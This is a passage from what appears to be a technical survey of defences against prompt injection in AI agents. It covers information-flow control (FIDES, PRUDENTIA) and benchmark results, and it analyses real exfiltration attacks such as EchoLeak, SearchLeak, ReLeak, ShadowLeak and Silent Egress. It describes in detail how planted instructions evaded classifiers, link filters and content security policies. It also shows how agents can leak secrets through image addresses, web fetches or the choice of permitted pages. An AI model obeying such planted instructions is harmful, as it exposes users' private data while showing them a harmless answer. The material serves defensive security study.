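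FIDES can instead restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed format, such as a Boolean (true or false). The inference software enforces the format by preventing the model from generating anything else. FIDES adds the answer's type to the answer's label and orders types by how much information they can hold. A Boolean holds less than a choice from a list, which holds less than free text. A policy could then let an untrusted Boolean influence a booking. Treating untrusted data as trusted in this way is called endorsement. A hostile review could still cause an unwanted booking by making the model answer "true", but it could not change the hotel or the dates.

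The label records the type of an answer but not how many answers the planner has received. The join of two Booleans is still a Boolean, so twenty yes-or-no questions would get the same label as one, even though they could transmit twenty bits. Costa and colleagues left constrained outputs out of their experiments because most of the tasks didn't need them, so their results don't show how well constrained outputs work.

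Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object in *The LLMbda Calculus* that such exceptions are hard to audit. When a policy lets a small value through, nobody can tell from that run whether the value was the harmless answer the designer intended or a leak.

### Explicit and implicit flows

An explicit flow passes on the secret data itself, for example in a summary. In an implicit flow, the secret affects what the program does, and an observer learns about the secret from that behaviour. Denning's program that set *b* to zero only if *a* was zero had an implicit flow. An agent would create one by following an instruction to book a hotel for a staff party only if a confidential database showed that the company had met its sales target. The hotel would receive no sales figures, but anyone who knew the condition could infer from the booking that the company had met its target.

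Noninterference, the strongest standard guarantee, covers both kinds of flow by requiring that changing a secret never changes anything an outsider can observe. Costa and colleagues considered this too restrictive, because an agent that had read a secret could then use almost no tools with publicly visible effects.

The FIDES paper proves a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Let *d₁* and *d₂* be two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, and let *g* be the combined effect on stored data of the steps the agent took starting from *d₁*. Explicit secrecy requires *g(d₁)* and *g(d₂)* to agree on all public data. The definition applies the same steps to both versions, so it doesn't cover cases where a different secret would have led the agent to take different steps. The proof also assumes a deterministic model and doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of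 network messages.

Garby and colleagues argue that this weaker property is poorly suited to systems where data can become instructions, because attackers can make implicit leaks efficient in such systems. They built a small programming language for agents and proved a form of noninterference for every program written in it, including those a model writes while the agent is running. The theorem accounts for the model's randomness but not for what an outsider can learn from whether a program finishes.

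FIDES offers some protection against deliberate implicit leaks. An attacker who wants to encode a secret in a series of actions must first control those actions, and the trusted-action policy prevents this for consequential calls. This protection doesn't help with the hotel booking, because the user asked for it, or with calls that no policy covers.

### What FIDES assumes

FIDES treats the user, the planner's model, and the tools and their descriptions as trusted, so its threat model excludes malicious tool descriptions and users who try to misuse the agent. Attackers can tamper with the data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls.

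The planner's model can make mistakes even though it is trusted. If it has read only trusted text but misunderstands a request and deletes the wrong folder, the call still satisfies the trusted-action policy. Capability restriction would help more here, because a sandbox that made the folder read-only would prevent the deletion regardless of why the model attempted it.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. They paired each task with every attack goal in the same setting, using planted text with instructions on which tools the agent should call.

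With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either planner.

Two choices by Costa and colleagues affect how much this zero means. First, after reading the logs, they discounted three attacks that AgentDojo's automatic grader had recorded as successful against FIDES with checks on. Across all the planners, the cases they discounted included calls that the policies had blocked, actions that the policies allowed, and planted text that changed only the wording of the agent's answer, such as a recommendation to visit a particular place. FIDES does not try to prevent that last kind of manipulation. Second, they labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so complete protection is roughly what one would expect from working code. Outside a benchmark, a designer has to label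 data without knowing where the attacks will come from.

The table gives the average share of tasks completed across the four settings when there was no attack:

| Model | Basic, no checks | FIDES, no checks | Basic, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 60.6% | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| o1 | 84.0% | 77.6% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

Under the same kind of policy checks, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more when both used o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Hiding data thus lets the planner complete some tasks that checks on the labels would otherwise block.

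Costa and colleagues also highlight a loss of only 6.3 points, but this figure applies only to o1 and compares the two planners with checks off, which leaves the agent unprotected. With GPT-4o the loss was 23.7 points, partly because that model often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model properly. With checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was about 23 points lower than an unprotected basic planner's with o1 and 34 points lower with GPT-4o.

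Many of the blocked tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file or message. Several banking tasks involve reading a document and then making a payment or changing account details based on it, which the trusted-action policy forbids. The right sequence of calls depended on data the agent had to read first in about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks, compared with 5% in office work. Better models make better use of variables, but they can't complete these tasks under the same policies without some form of endorsement.

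With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks, while the basic planner completed 73%. Many of these tasks used tools that could run in an untrusted context anyway, so hiding data made the tasks harder without permitting any more tool calls.

### PRUDENTIA and the cost of asking people

AgentDojo counts a blocked task as a failure, but a real product could ask the user for approval. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure how often an agent has to ask. Their "HITL load" (human-in-the-loop load) is the total number of human interventions across the tasks an agent completes successfully. A second measure, TCR@*k*, is the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* interventions each, so TCR@0 is the share it completes with none.

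These measures give a fairer comparison with agents that have no labels, since cautious products already ask for approval before most consequential actions. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent that asked every time needed an average of 48.2 approvals on AgentDojo. Adding labels, so that the agent asked only when a call failed a policy, reduced this to 32.4 without changing how many tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 18.8.

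Kolluri and colleagues then built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. FIDES does not give its planner's model the policies, so the model may open a variable unnecessarily and lose access to a tool it needs later. PRUDENTIA gives the model the policies and the state of its context, and instructs it to write a plan before opening any variable.

It also lets the model ask the user to endorse data. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential call. If the agent reads the list as untrusted data, the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the context stays trusted and the agent can make the calls without asking again. When a task needs at most one consequential call, the model can skip endorsement and ask for approval later if necessary.

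The benefit depended on the model:

| Model | Interventions, FIDES | Interventions, PRUDENTIA | Completed alone, FIDES | Completed alone, PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |

The headline reduction of up to 1.9 times was measured with o4-mini. The improvement with GPT-5 was much larger, but GPT-4o did worse with PRUDENTIA on both measures, so a planner that reasons about policies seems to need a model that reasons well. With GPT-4o, the only model for which Kolluri and colleagues estimated the price, PRUDENTIA cost about two to two and a half times as much to run as FIDES.

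No one approved anything in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that failed a policy during tasks without attacks and assumed that a user would approve them. They also assumed that a user would reject any consequential call caused by an injection. Endorsing ten items at once is less tiring than approving ten calls separately, but a user who overlooks an eleventh item planted by an attacker will endorse that too.

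Garby and colleagues ran 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks against an agent that could endorse data in its own plan, and two succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement, the attack failed, but so did the legitimate task, because a real bill and a forged one get the same label if they arrive in the same file.

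PRUDENTIA has no similar shortcut for declassification. Whether private data may be disclosed depends on who receives it and why, so Kolluri and colleagues prefer that the user approve each call.

### Calls that the policies skip

FIDES and PRUDENTIA always allow calls that the designer has classified as "non-consequential". If a designer puts a web-fetching tool in this category because fetching a page changes nothing, the password-reset attack on the mail assistant becomes possible again. After the planner opens the attacker's email and then the email containing the code, the context label is as strict as it can be, but no policy checks that label before the agent fetches a URL that includes the code.

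Costa and colleagues' experiments may have had this weakness. Their list of policies covers 27 AgentDojo tools, including `post_webpage` and `download_file`, but omits `get_webpage`, which Shavit found unsafe to exempt. If unlisted tools had no policy, the agent could fetch any page, no matter what it had already read.

Microsoft has since proposed a better rule while adding experimental label checks to its own and GitHub's agent tools. A read-only tool may always run if it contacts nothing outside, but if it reaches the open world, all its arguments must be public. This would stop the password-reset leak if the tool's description is accurate. It would also stop the agent from searching the web with anything it wrote after reading private data, unless FIDES had kept that data in a variable. In Costa and colleagues' experiments, FIDES hid untrusted data this way, but not private data.

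Missing labels on data cause a similar problem. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced FIDES as an experimental part of the company's Agent Framework, warned that the framework would treat results from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation gives a safer default, untrusted and public, and describes it as failing closed, which is true for integrity but not for confidentiality. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads private files, the framework still treats the files' contents as public, and a confidentiality check will let the agent post them anywhere.

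## How Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked data without a sending tool

Policies on tool calls can't stop data that leaves without a tool call. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant's answer included an image whose address contained private data, and the user's browser sent out that data when it tried to load the image. The security firm Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it that June. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a case study based on public information, with no experiments of its own.

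Copilot is the assistant built into Outlook, Teams, Word and Microsoft's other office software. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the user's mail, files and chats for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's context. Only employees can use their organisation's Copilot, but anyone can email an employee text that Copilot may later retrieve. Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot could not send email on its own.

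### From an unread email to an outside server

The attacker first had to get the email into Copilot's context. Ravia's team wrote a long email with sections presented as guides to onboarding, leave of absence and other common subjects, and put the same instructions in each. The team did not know how Copilot's retrieval worked, but in its demonstration Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything, though the victim still had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email.

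Microsoft ran a classifier to catch prompt injections before they reached the model. The attacker got the email past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. The instructions were to find the most sensitive information in the context and put it into a web address on the attacker's server.

Copilot also filtered external links out of its answers. It writes answers in Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text that has several ways of writing a link. The filter removed links with the address directly after the link text, but missed those with the address on a separate line. The user would have had to click such a link, so Ravia's team used an image instead. Images can be written in the same form, and a browser requests an image as soon as it displays the answer.

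The last defence was a Content Security Policy, a list of the hosts from which the browser may load a page's images. It blocked the attacker's server but allowed Microsoft services that would fetch any address they received. One, in SharePoint, worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Another, in Teams, had no such condition, so the final version of the image address pointed to Teams and contained the attacker's address with the stolen data. When the browser requested the image, Teams fetched the attacker's address and so sent the data to the attacker's server.

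The email also told its "recipient" not to mention it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not cite it as a source. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image. The attack could have leaked anything in the model's context, including earlier chat messages and retrieved files.

Ravia compares Copilot to a privileged program that an unprivileged program uses to reach protected data. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, because Copilot used the employee's access to carry out an outsider's instructions.

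Microsoft's advisory, as copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) also lists a lower score of 7.5. Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Ravia says the team knows of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack.

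### What an inventory of tools leaves out

Someone reviewing Copilot's tools for this task would have found only ways to search and read, and each tool could truthfully have carried the Model Context Protocol's read-only hint. The model only wrote an answer to its user, and the browser sent the data out when it displayed that answer. Copilot therefore had all three parts of the lethal trifecta, but its means of external communication was the display rather than a tool.

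A review of an agent's sinks has to include whatever happens to its output. If the interface loads images automatically, the agent can trigger a web request by writing an image address. A clickable link is a weaker sink because the user has to click it, but they may have no reason to suspect a link in an answer they asked for.

Requiring approval for the obvious sending tools would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the attack did not need to send an email. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it (Microsoft, 2025).

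Microsoft's account, published the month after EchoLeak, lists images and clickable links separately from tool calls as ways for data to leave. Microsoft says that, after an earlier report by the researcher Johann Rehberger, it had blocked leaks through images "deterministically", meaning with rules that hold whatever the model does. It also says it looks for variants when it fixes a reported flaw. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short commentary with the same title as Ravia's article, notes that similar leaks had already appeared in a dozen products. Microsoft's rules for images still had gaps, and researchers kept finding more after EchoLeak.

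### What recurred after the first fix

Researchers published at least four more sets of attacks on Copilot products over the next year and a half. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported one of them, CoSnitch, in August 2026. It used malicious links and tampered with Copilot's stored memory, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. The table compares the other three with EchoLeak:

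| Attack | Product | How the instructions arrived | How the data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Unread email | Image address, forwarded by Teams |
| Reprompt, January 2026 | Copilot Personal | Link containing a ready-made question | Copilot's own web requests |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Link containing a ready-made question | Image address, forwarded by Bing |
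| ReLeak, December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Unread email | Image address forwarded by Bing, link to a saved file, or code |

*Reprompt* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. Varonis says the attack did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link with the attacker's prompt written into its address, and Copilot carried out the prompt as if the user had typed it. In the prompt, the attacker told Copilot to fetch a page from an address containing the user's data. Copilot removed the data from the first request but not from later ones, so the attacker told it to make every request twice. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, even after the user had closed the chat.

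Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) used the same kind of link against the business product. The injected text told Copilot to search the user's mail, take the title of a message and put it into an image address. Titles alone can be valuable, because some contain login codes.

Microsoft protected against unsafe output by turning it into a code block, which a browser displays as text without loading any images in it. But Copilot did this only after finishing the answer. The browser displayed the answer piece by piece as the model wrote it, so it had already requested the image by then.

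The Content Security Policy still prevented the browser from contacting the attacker directly, but it allowed requests to Bing. When Bing's search-by-image feature is given the address of a picture, Microsoft's servers fetch the picture from that address, so Bing forwarded the data just as Teams had in EchoLeak. The list of permitted hosts that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing.

Microsoft fixed SearchLeak and rated it critical, though The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports severity scores of only 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) records no attacks that exploited the flaw.

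Ravia's team, now part of the security company Cato Networks, returned to Microsoft 365 Copilot in December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents three zero-click attacks, each again starting with an email. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists the three ways data left Copilot and notes that a documented safeguard, a sandbox that should have blocked outbound traffic, failed. Microsoft fixed the flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real-world use of the attacks.

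One of the three attacks sent its data through Bing in an image address, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). The earliest ReLeak fix came three months after Varonis published SearchLeak, so the SearchLeak fix apparently left another way to use Bing. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes Cato's researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made". Cato has an interest in saying so because it sells protection for AI systems, but the repeated use of image addresses and forwarding services supports its view. Microsoft had blocked particular routes, while browsers still loaded images from addresses the model had written.

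### Restricting images and outside mail

A closed list of image hosts is a form of capability restriction, and it stopped direct requests to the attacker's server. It fails when a permitted host forwards requests, as an approved server did in AIR's attack on Vercel Sandbox. Varonis advises companies to review every permitted host that fetches addresses supplied by users. Reviewing Copilot's 2025 list would be a lot of work. It had about 30 entries, and some covered whole families of sites, including all of SharePoint, where an attacker can also set up a site.

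Copilot would be safer if it did not load images from addresses the model has written. Checkmarx, an application security company, reports that Google's Gemini assistant does not display external images, which closes the route EchoLeak used. Microsoft would have to treat Bing and Teams as external, although it owns both. This seems a small loss for an assistant that mostly answers questions about mail and documents. The software could still show a chart from an internal file by retrieving the file directly rather than through a web address from the model.

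The check also has to run before the browser displays anything. Copilot could hold back each answer until it was complete, but users would wait longer. Checking each piece before displaying it would avoid most of that delay.

External links are harder to give up. An employee may want to open a supplier's delivery-tracking page from an answer, and without a link they would have to find the original email. But if links remain, the version of EchoLeak that needs one click from the user remains possible.

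Another restriction would limit what Copilot reads. Reddy and Gujral propose that it answer from internal sources by default and include outside material only when the user explicitly asks. They also suggest that each answer use sources from only one level of trust. EchoLeak would then fail because the attacker's email and the company's files would not be in the same context.

This rule would make Copilot much less convenient to use. Suppose an employee asks whether the delivery dates in a supplier's latest email fit the contract. Copilot needs both the outside email and the internal contract to answer, so under the strict version of the rule the employee would have to ask about each separately and compare the answers. The rule would also do little against SearchLeak, because that attack's instructions arrived in a link. Copilot could defend against it by waiting for the user to confirm any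 question that came from a link.

### Treating the display as a sink

Microsoft 365 already has "sensitivity labels", which Microsoft describes as controlling which files Copilot may use. This is a form of capability restriction. A file that Copilot cannot read cannot leak through it, but Copilot also cannot use that file to answer questions. The labels do not track a file's contents after Copilot has read it. FIDES does track data, but Microsoft mentions it only as research.

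With information-flow control, the supplier's email would be labeled untrusted and readable by the supplier and the employee. The contract might be labeled trusted and readable by the employee and the legal team. Once the model had read both, its context would be untrusted and readable only by the employee. Copilot could still show the employee its answer, but loading an outside image would send part of that answer to a server that isn't allowed to read it. If the supplier's email contained EchoLeak's instructions, the image request would violate both of FIDES's policies, trusted action and permitted flow, even if the classifier had judged the email harmless.

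This works only if the designer treats displaying an answer as an action that can send data. FIDES checks only tool calls. If its quarantined model read the hostile email together with a private file, the model could write an image address into its answer. FIDES would pass that answer to the interface, and the browser would load the image. The check therefore has to cover each request the browser makes while displaying an answer. Such a check would work regardless of which Markdown notation the model used, so the gap in Copilot's link filter would not matter.

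The labels also have to be correct. If the designer treated Bing as part of Microsoft's trusted services and allowed it to receive private data, the SearchLeak request would pass the confidentiality check. FIDES also treats the user's request as trusted, so the text in SearchLeak's link would count as trusted unless the designer labelled text from links separately. A planner that kept the retrieved email in a variable would then still have a trusted context. Under FIDES's permissive rule, a trusted context would be enough to allow the image request, but requiring permitted flow would block it.

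These checks would restrict Copilot less than separating outside mail from internal files, because the employee could still ask about the supplier's email and the contract together. Outside images would almost never load, since nearly every useful answer draws on private data. For the same reason, labelling the whole context would block external links, including the supplier's real tracking page. Copilot could make an exception for links copied exactly from an email, since their addresses contain nothing the sender doesn't already know. But an attacker could include many different links and tell the model to choose one according to a secret, so that a click would reveal the secret.

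## Web fetching as a way to send data

In EchoLeak, the user's browser sent the data out when it displayed Copilot's answer. An agent that can fetch web pages can send data out itself by putting it in the address it requests. Websites commonly log those addresses, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack on a real counterpart to the hypothetical mail assistant, ChatGPT with access to a user's Gmail and the web. The user only had to give ChatGPT an ordinary task for the attack to work. OpenAI's servers then sent the private data out directly, so a filter on the user's own computer would not have detected it. OpenAI confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

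### The Silent Egress experiment

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often a hostile page could make an agent leak a secret this way. They ran everything locally with qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model. When the user mentioned a web address, the agent's software automatically fetched the page and put its title, description, text and links into the model's context. The context already contained a secret, such as an API key, and the model could make web requests.

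The user always asked for a summary of the page. In one example, the page's description, which a browser doesn't display, contained an instruction for the agent to check its connection by requesting an address on the attacker's server that ended with the key.

Lan and colleagues planted the instructions in four parts of the page. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, and the instructions asked for the secret either whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. It never contacted the server in 120 control runs with harmless pages, so the planted instructions were the cause.

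In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent leaked the secret only through web requests and gave the user a harmless answer. Checking only the agent's answers would have missed these leaks.

Splitting the secret is meant to defeat filters that look for a whole key in a single request, but it made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs when asked for the whole secret, but in 185 of 240 when asked for pieces. The share of runs in which the first request contained a detectable part of the secret fell from 96.7% to 26.3%.

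The leak figures for split secrets are inconsistent, however. The paper gives 15.8% for the first three requests taken together, which is lower than its figure for the first request alone and impossible under its own definition. Lan and colleagues also don't report how often all four pieces arrived, so it's unclear how often an attacker could have reassembled the secret.

They then tested defences against one version of the attack, with 30 runs each:

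| Defence | Agent tried to contact the server | Request got through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Telling the model to ignore instructions in web content | 67% | 67% |
| Marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these prompts | 57% | 57% |
| List of allowed domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
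| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

The list of allowed domains gives the clearest result. The model tried to leak the secret every time, and the software blocked every attempt. But the attacker's domain was obviously not on the list, and Lan and colleagues did not measure how much legitimate browsing the list would block.

The results for the other filters are weaker. The filter for suspicious addresses blocks any path containing "collect", a word that appears in the paper's own sample attacks, so an attacker might only need to rename the path to get past it. The filter for random-looking text had nothing to block. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such text because of the monitoring, but the filter acts only after the model has made a request, so the model probably had no way of knowing about it.

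The 88% is not a good estimate for current products because the model was small, its system prompt contained little beyond the format for calling tools, and the secret was already in its context. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably, but Shavit's pilot with a current agent, in which no attacks succeeded, suggests otherwise. A useful, harmless answer is not evidence that the agent leaked nothing, and this finding is more likely to apply to current products.

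### Tools that run without approval because they read

Products often require approval only for tools that change something. Kolluri and colleagues report, for example, that GitHub Copilot Chat in the code editor VS Code could make read-only calls without approval but needed it for others. This works well for reading a project file, but a web fetch classed as read-only can send that file's contents to an outside server.

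Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found this problem in one of the eight coding agents they examined in *Takedown*. They kept the agents anonymous while vendors dealt with the reports. Four of the eight had a built-in tool for fetching web pages, and one of these, called A4, used it without asking the user. An attacker who planted an instruction could therefore make A4 send out anything in its context, which by default included the files the user had open. A4 also read files outside the project without asking, so the attacker could obtain any file the user could read.

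Another agent, A1, always required the user's approval before using its own fetch tool. But it let extensions set whether their tools needed approval, and Microsoft's web-search extension did not require it. Of the ten most-installed extensions that offered tools to A1, seven skipped approval. A user who had seen an approval prompt before A1 fetched a page could reasonably, but wrongly, have expected one before every web request.

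GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes two similar routes that a GitHub security researcher found in Copilot Chat. The agent could read files automatically, and its fetch tool skipped approval for trusted websites. VS Code checked for those sites by matching text instead of parsing the address, so an attacker's address passed if it had `.github.com` in its path. Instructions planted in a GitHub issue made the agent read the user's access token, send it to the researcher's site and tell the user there was nothing to worry about. The second route used a browser tool meant for testing local websites, which also opened external ones without approval. Both tools now require approval before opening a new address.

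Some current products do better by requiring approval for web access. Copilot's command-line version runs read-only operations automatically but, according to GitHub, requires approval for web access. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that Copilot users in the editor can approve fetches by host. This is much narrower than approving the whole tool, but once the user has approved a host for the session, the agent can request any address on it. If the host belongs to an attacker, that one approval is enough to let the agent send data to the attacker.

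### What the two MCP hints add to each other

For tools from outside the product, the client often has to rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) hints `readOnlyHint` and `openWorldHint`, which are set by the developer of the tool's server. The MCP project gives web search as an example of an open world and access to a memory store as an example of a closed one.

The two hints divide tools into four groups:

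| | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Search the user's notes | Fetch a web page |
| Makes changes | Delete a note | Send an email |

With both hints, a client can run the search automatically and examine the fetch more closely.

If a developer sets neither hint, the client should assume that the tool makes changes and reaches the open world. These defaults are cautious, but a developer can override them with a false or careless hint. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema* therefore instructs clients never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server.

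In practice, several clients give `readOnlyHint` more weight. ChatGPT asks for confirmation before write actions by default and uses `readOnlyHint` to identify tools that only read, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*. Codex's "writes" approval mode runs a tool marked read-only without a prompt unless it is also marked destructive, according to Vaughan's *The Writes Mode* (2026). Neither rule, as described, depends on where the request goes.

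VS Code's older Local mode, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, uses both hints. According to VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, `readOnlyHint` affects whether the user has to confirm a call before it runs, and `openWorldHint` affects whether they have to confirm its result. Checking the result helps keep planted instructions out of the context, but by then the request has already sent out any secret in its address. The guide also warns developers not to assume that `readOnlyHint` bypasses approval in the newer Copilot mode.

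Developers also disagree about what counts as open-world. Outreach, which makes sales software, marks all its tools as open-world because they contact its own servers, but its *Tool Annotations* describes read-only tools as "safe to auto-approve". That may be reasonable for a tool that contacts only Outreach, but a tool that can fetch any page on the web also fits the read-only and open-world hints. The hints don't show who receives the request or whether the agent has read anything private, and a client needs to know both to judge whether a fetch could leak data.

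### How 32 permitted pages can reveal a login code

Suppose an agent can fetch pages only from a fixed list of 32 on one website, and cannot add anything to their addresses. An attacker who can see which page it fetches, perhaps by running the site or reading its logs, can learn up to 5 bits from each fetch, because the agent is choosing among 32 = 2⁵ pages. If the attacker also sees the order, *k* fetches from *N* pages can reveal up to *k* × log₂ *N* bits.

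A six-digit login code has a million possible values. Three fetches allow only 32³ = 32,768 sequences, but four allow 32⁴ = 1,048,576, which is enough to give every code its own sequence. Suppose the planted instructions number the pages from 0 to 31 and the code is 493027. The agent writes the code in base 32:

493027 = (15 × 32³) + (1 × 32²) + (15 × 32) + 3

It then fetches pages 15, 1, 15 and 3, and the attacker reverses the calculation. A model that is bad at arithmetic could instead assign each of the ten digits to its own page and make six fetches.

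Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a similar attack on ChatGPT. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from modifying web addresses after Radware's earlier reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. So Radware supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit and one for spaces, then told ChatGPT to open them in the order that spelled out the secret. With 37 addresses to choose from, each fetch could reveal about 5.2 bits.

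A list of permitted pages still makes theft much slower. An agent that can write its own addresses can send a long passage of text in one request. With the 32 permitted pages, each fetch carries only 5 bits, so a 256-bit cryptographic key takes 52 fetches and a document of 10,000 8-bit characters takes 16,000. Limiting the number of fetches per session would therefore protect documents well, but it would not prevent a leak of 20 bits, because that takes only four fetches, which are unremarkable for an agent doing research.

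The calculation also assumes that an attacker can see which of the 32 pages the agent requests. If no attacker can, the fetches leak nothing. Lists that permit whole domains are less certain to prevent leaks. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Cowork limited web traffic to a list of domains by default, and that the security firm PromptArmor extracted files through one of them, Anthropic's own API.

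### Why the labels on arguments are not enough

In the example with 32 pages, every address is public. The code affects only which address the agent chooses, so this is an implicit flow, and a check of the address alone can miss it.

Microsoft has proposed a rule that open-world reads take only public arguments. Whether it would stop the four fetches depends on how the system labels an address. If everything the model writes gets the context label, an address it writes after reading the code counts as private, and the rule blocks the fetch. If the system instead labels an address by where its text came from, an address copied from a public list stays public, and all four fetches pass.

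FIDES's permitted-flow policy has the same gap. Kolluri and colleagues distinguish the label on the decision to call a tool from the labels on the call's arguments, but permitted flow restricts only the data being sent. To prevent leaks through the choice of page, the policy must also require that anyone who sees the request be allowed to read the context in which the model made the decision.

The trusted-action policy does check the decision, but only for untrusted influence. It would block Radware's attack if the designer counted fetching as a consequential action, but then the agent could not follow a link from any web page it had read. The policy would also miss leaks that involve no attacker. Suppose a user asks an agent to read their blood-test results and fetch the relevant page from a medical website. The user's request is trusted and the page's address is public, but the website's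 operator can infer the diagnosis from the choice of page.

### Remedies compared

To prevent the leak completely, a designer has to make the requests independent of private data or hide them from outsiders. There are four main ways to do this:

| Remedy | What an outside server can still learn | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing | All live information |
| Fixed queries | Only that the agent ran | Pages the agent discovers it needs later |
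| Cached pages | Nothing about the agent's choice | Pages that are new, personal or missing from the cache |
| Public-only context | Public data the agent has read | Web access after the agent reads anything private |

With fixed queries, the software decides what to fetch before the agent reads any private data, and makes every request regardless of what the agent finds. An agent preparing an expense report could download the full table of exchange rates before opening the receipts, so the server wouldn't learn which currencies the user had spent. If the agent could skip requests it turned out not to need, the missing requests would reveal information about the private data.

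A cache stores copies of pages that someone fetched in advance. The agent can choose freely among them because the original websites don't see which ones it reads, though whoever runs the cache does. If a page is missing, the software has to return an error, because fetching the live page would reveal the agent's choice to the website.

OpenAI has a partial version of this. Its crawler keeps a list of the addresses it has encountered, and ChatGPT opens those automatically but treats newly constructed ones as unsafe, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. This prevents an attacker from having a secret written into a new address, but by itself it would not stop one who published 32 pages and waited for the crawler to find them, because ChatGPT still visits the live site. Reading the crawler's stored copy would close that gap. Safe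 Url, another OpenAI check, is meant to detect when information from the conversation would reach a third party. If it detects this, OpenAI either shows the user what the agent would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

A public-only rule lets the agent use open-world reading tools only while everything in its context is public. The Model Context Protocol project gives a version of this rule as an example policy, which blocks open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. A hostile page can still hijack the agent and make it fetch other pages, but the agent has no private data to send. This protection depends on the designer labeling the user's request correctly. FIDES normally treats the request as public, although a question about an illness or a planned takeover can be as sensitive as any file.

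An agent that researches public topics loses almost nothing under the public-only rule. The rule would bar a coding agent such as A4 from the web altogether, because the user's open files are in its context from the start. A cache of programming documentation would suit it better, since thousands of developers need the same pages. The mail assistant is the hardest case. If its user asks where a parcel is, the tracking address appears only in a private message, nobody will have cached the page, and the answer has to be current. The assistant would have to show the user the full address and ask before opening it.

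## The GitHub server attack and the labels that would stop it

If an agent has permission to publish data, an attacker can get the data out without hiding it in a web address. The security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated this in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) using GitHub's MCP server, which lets an agent read and change its user's repositories. The user in the demonstration had several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game. Anyone on GitHub can open an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository. The attacker opened one asking for a section about the game's author, based on all the author's other repositories.

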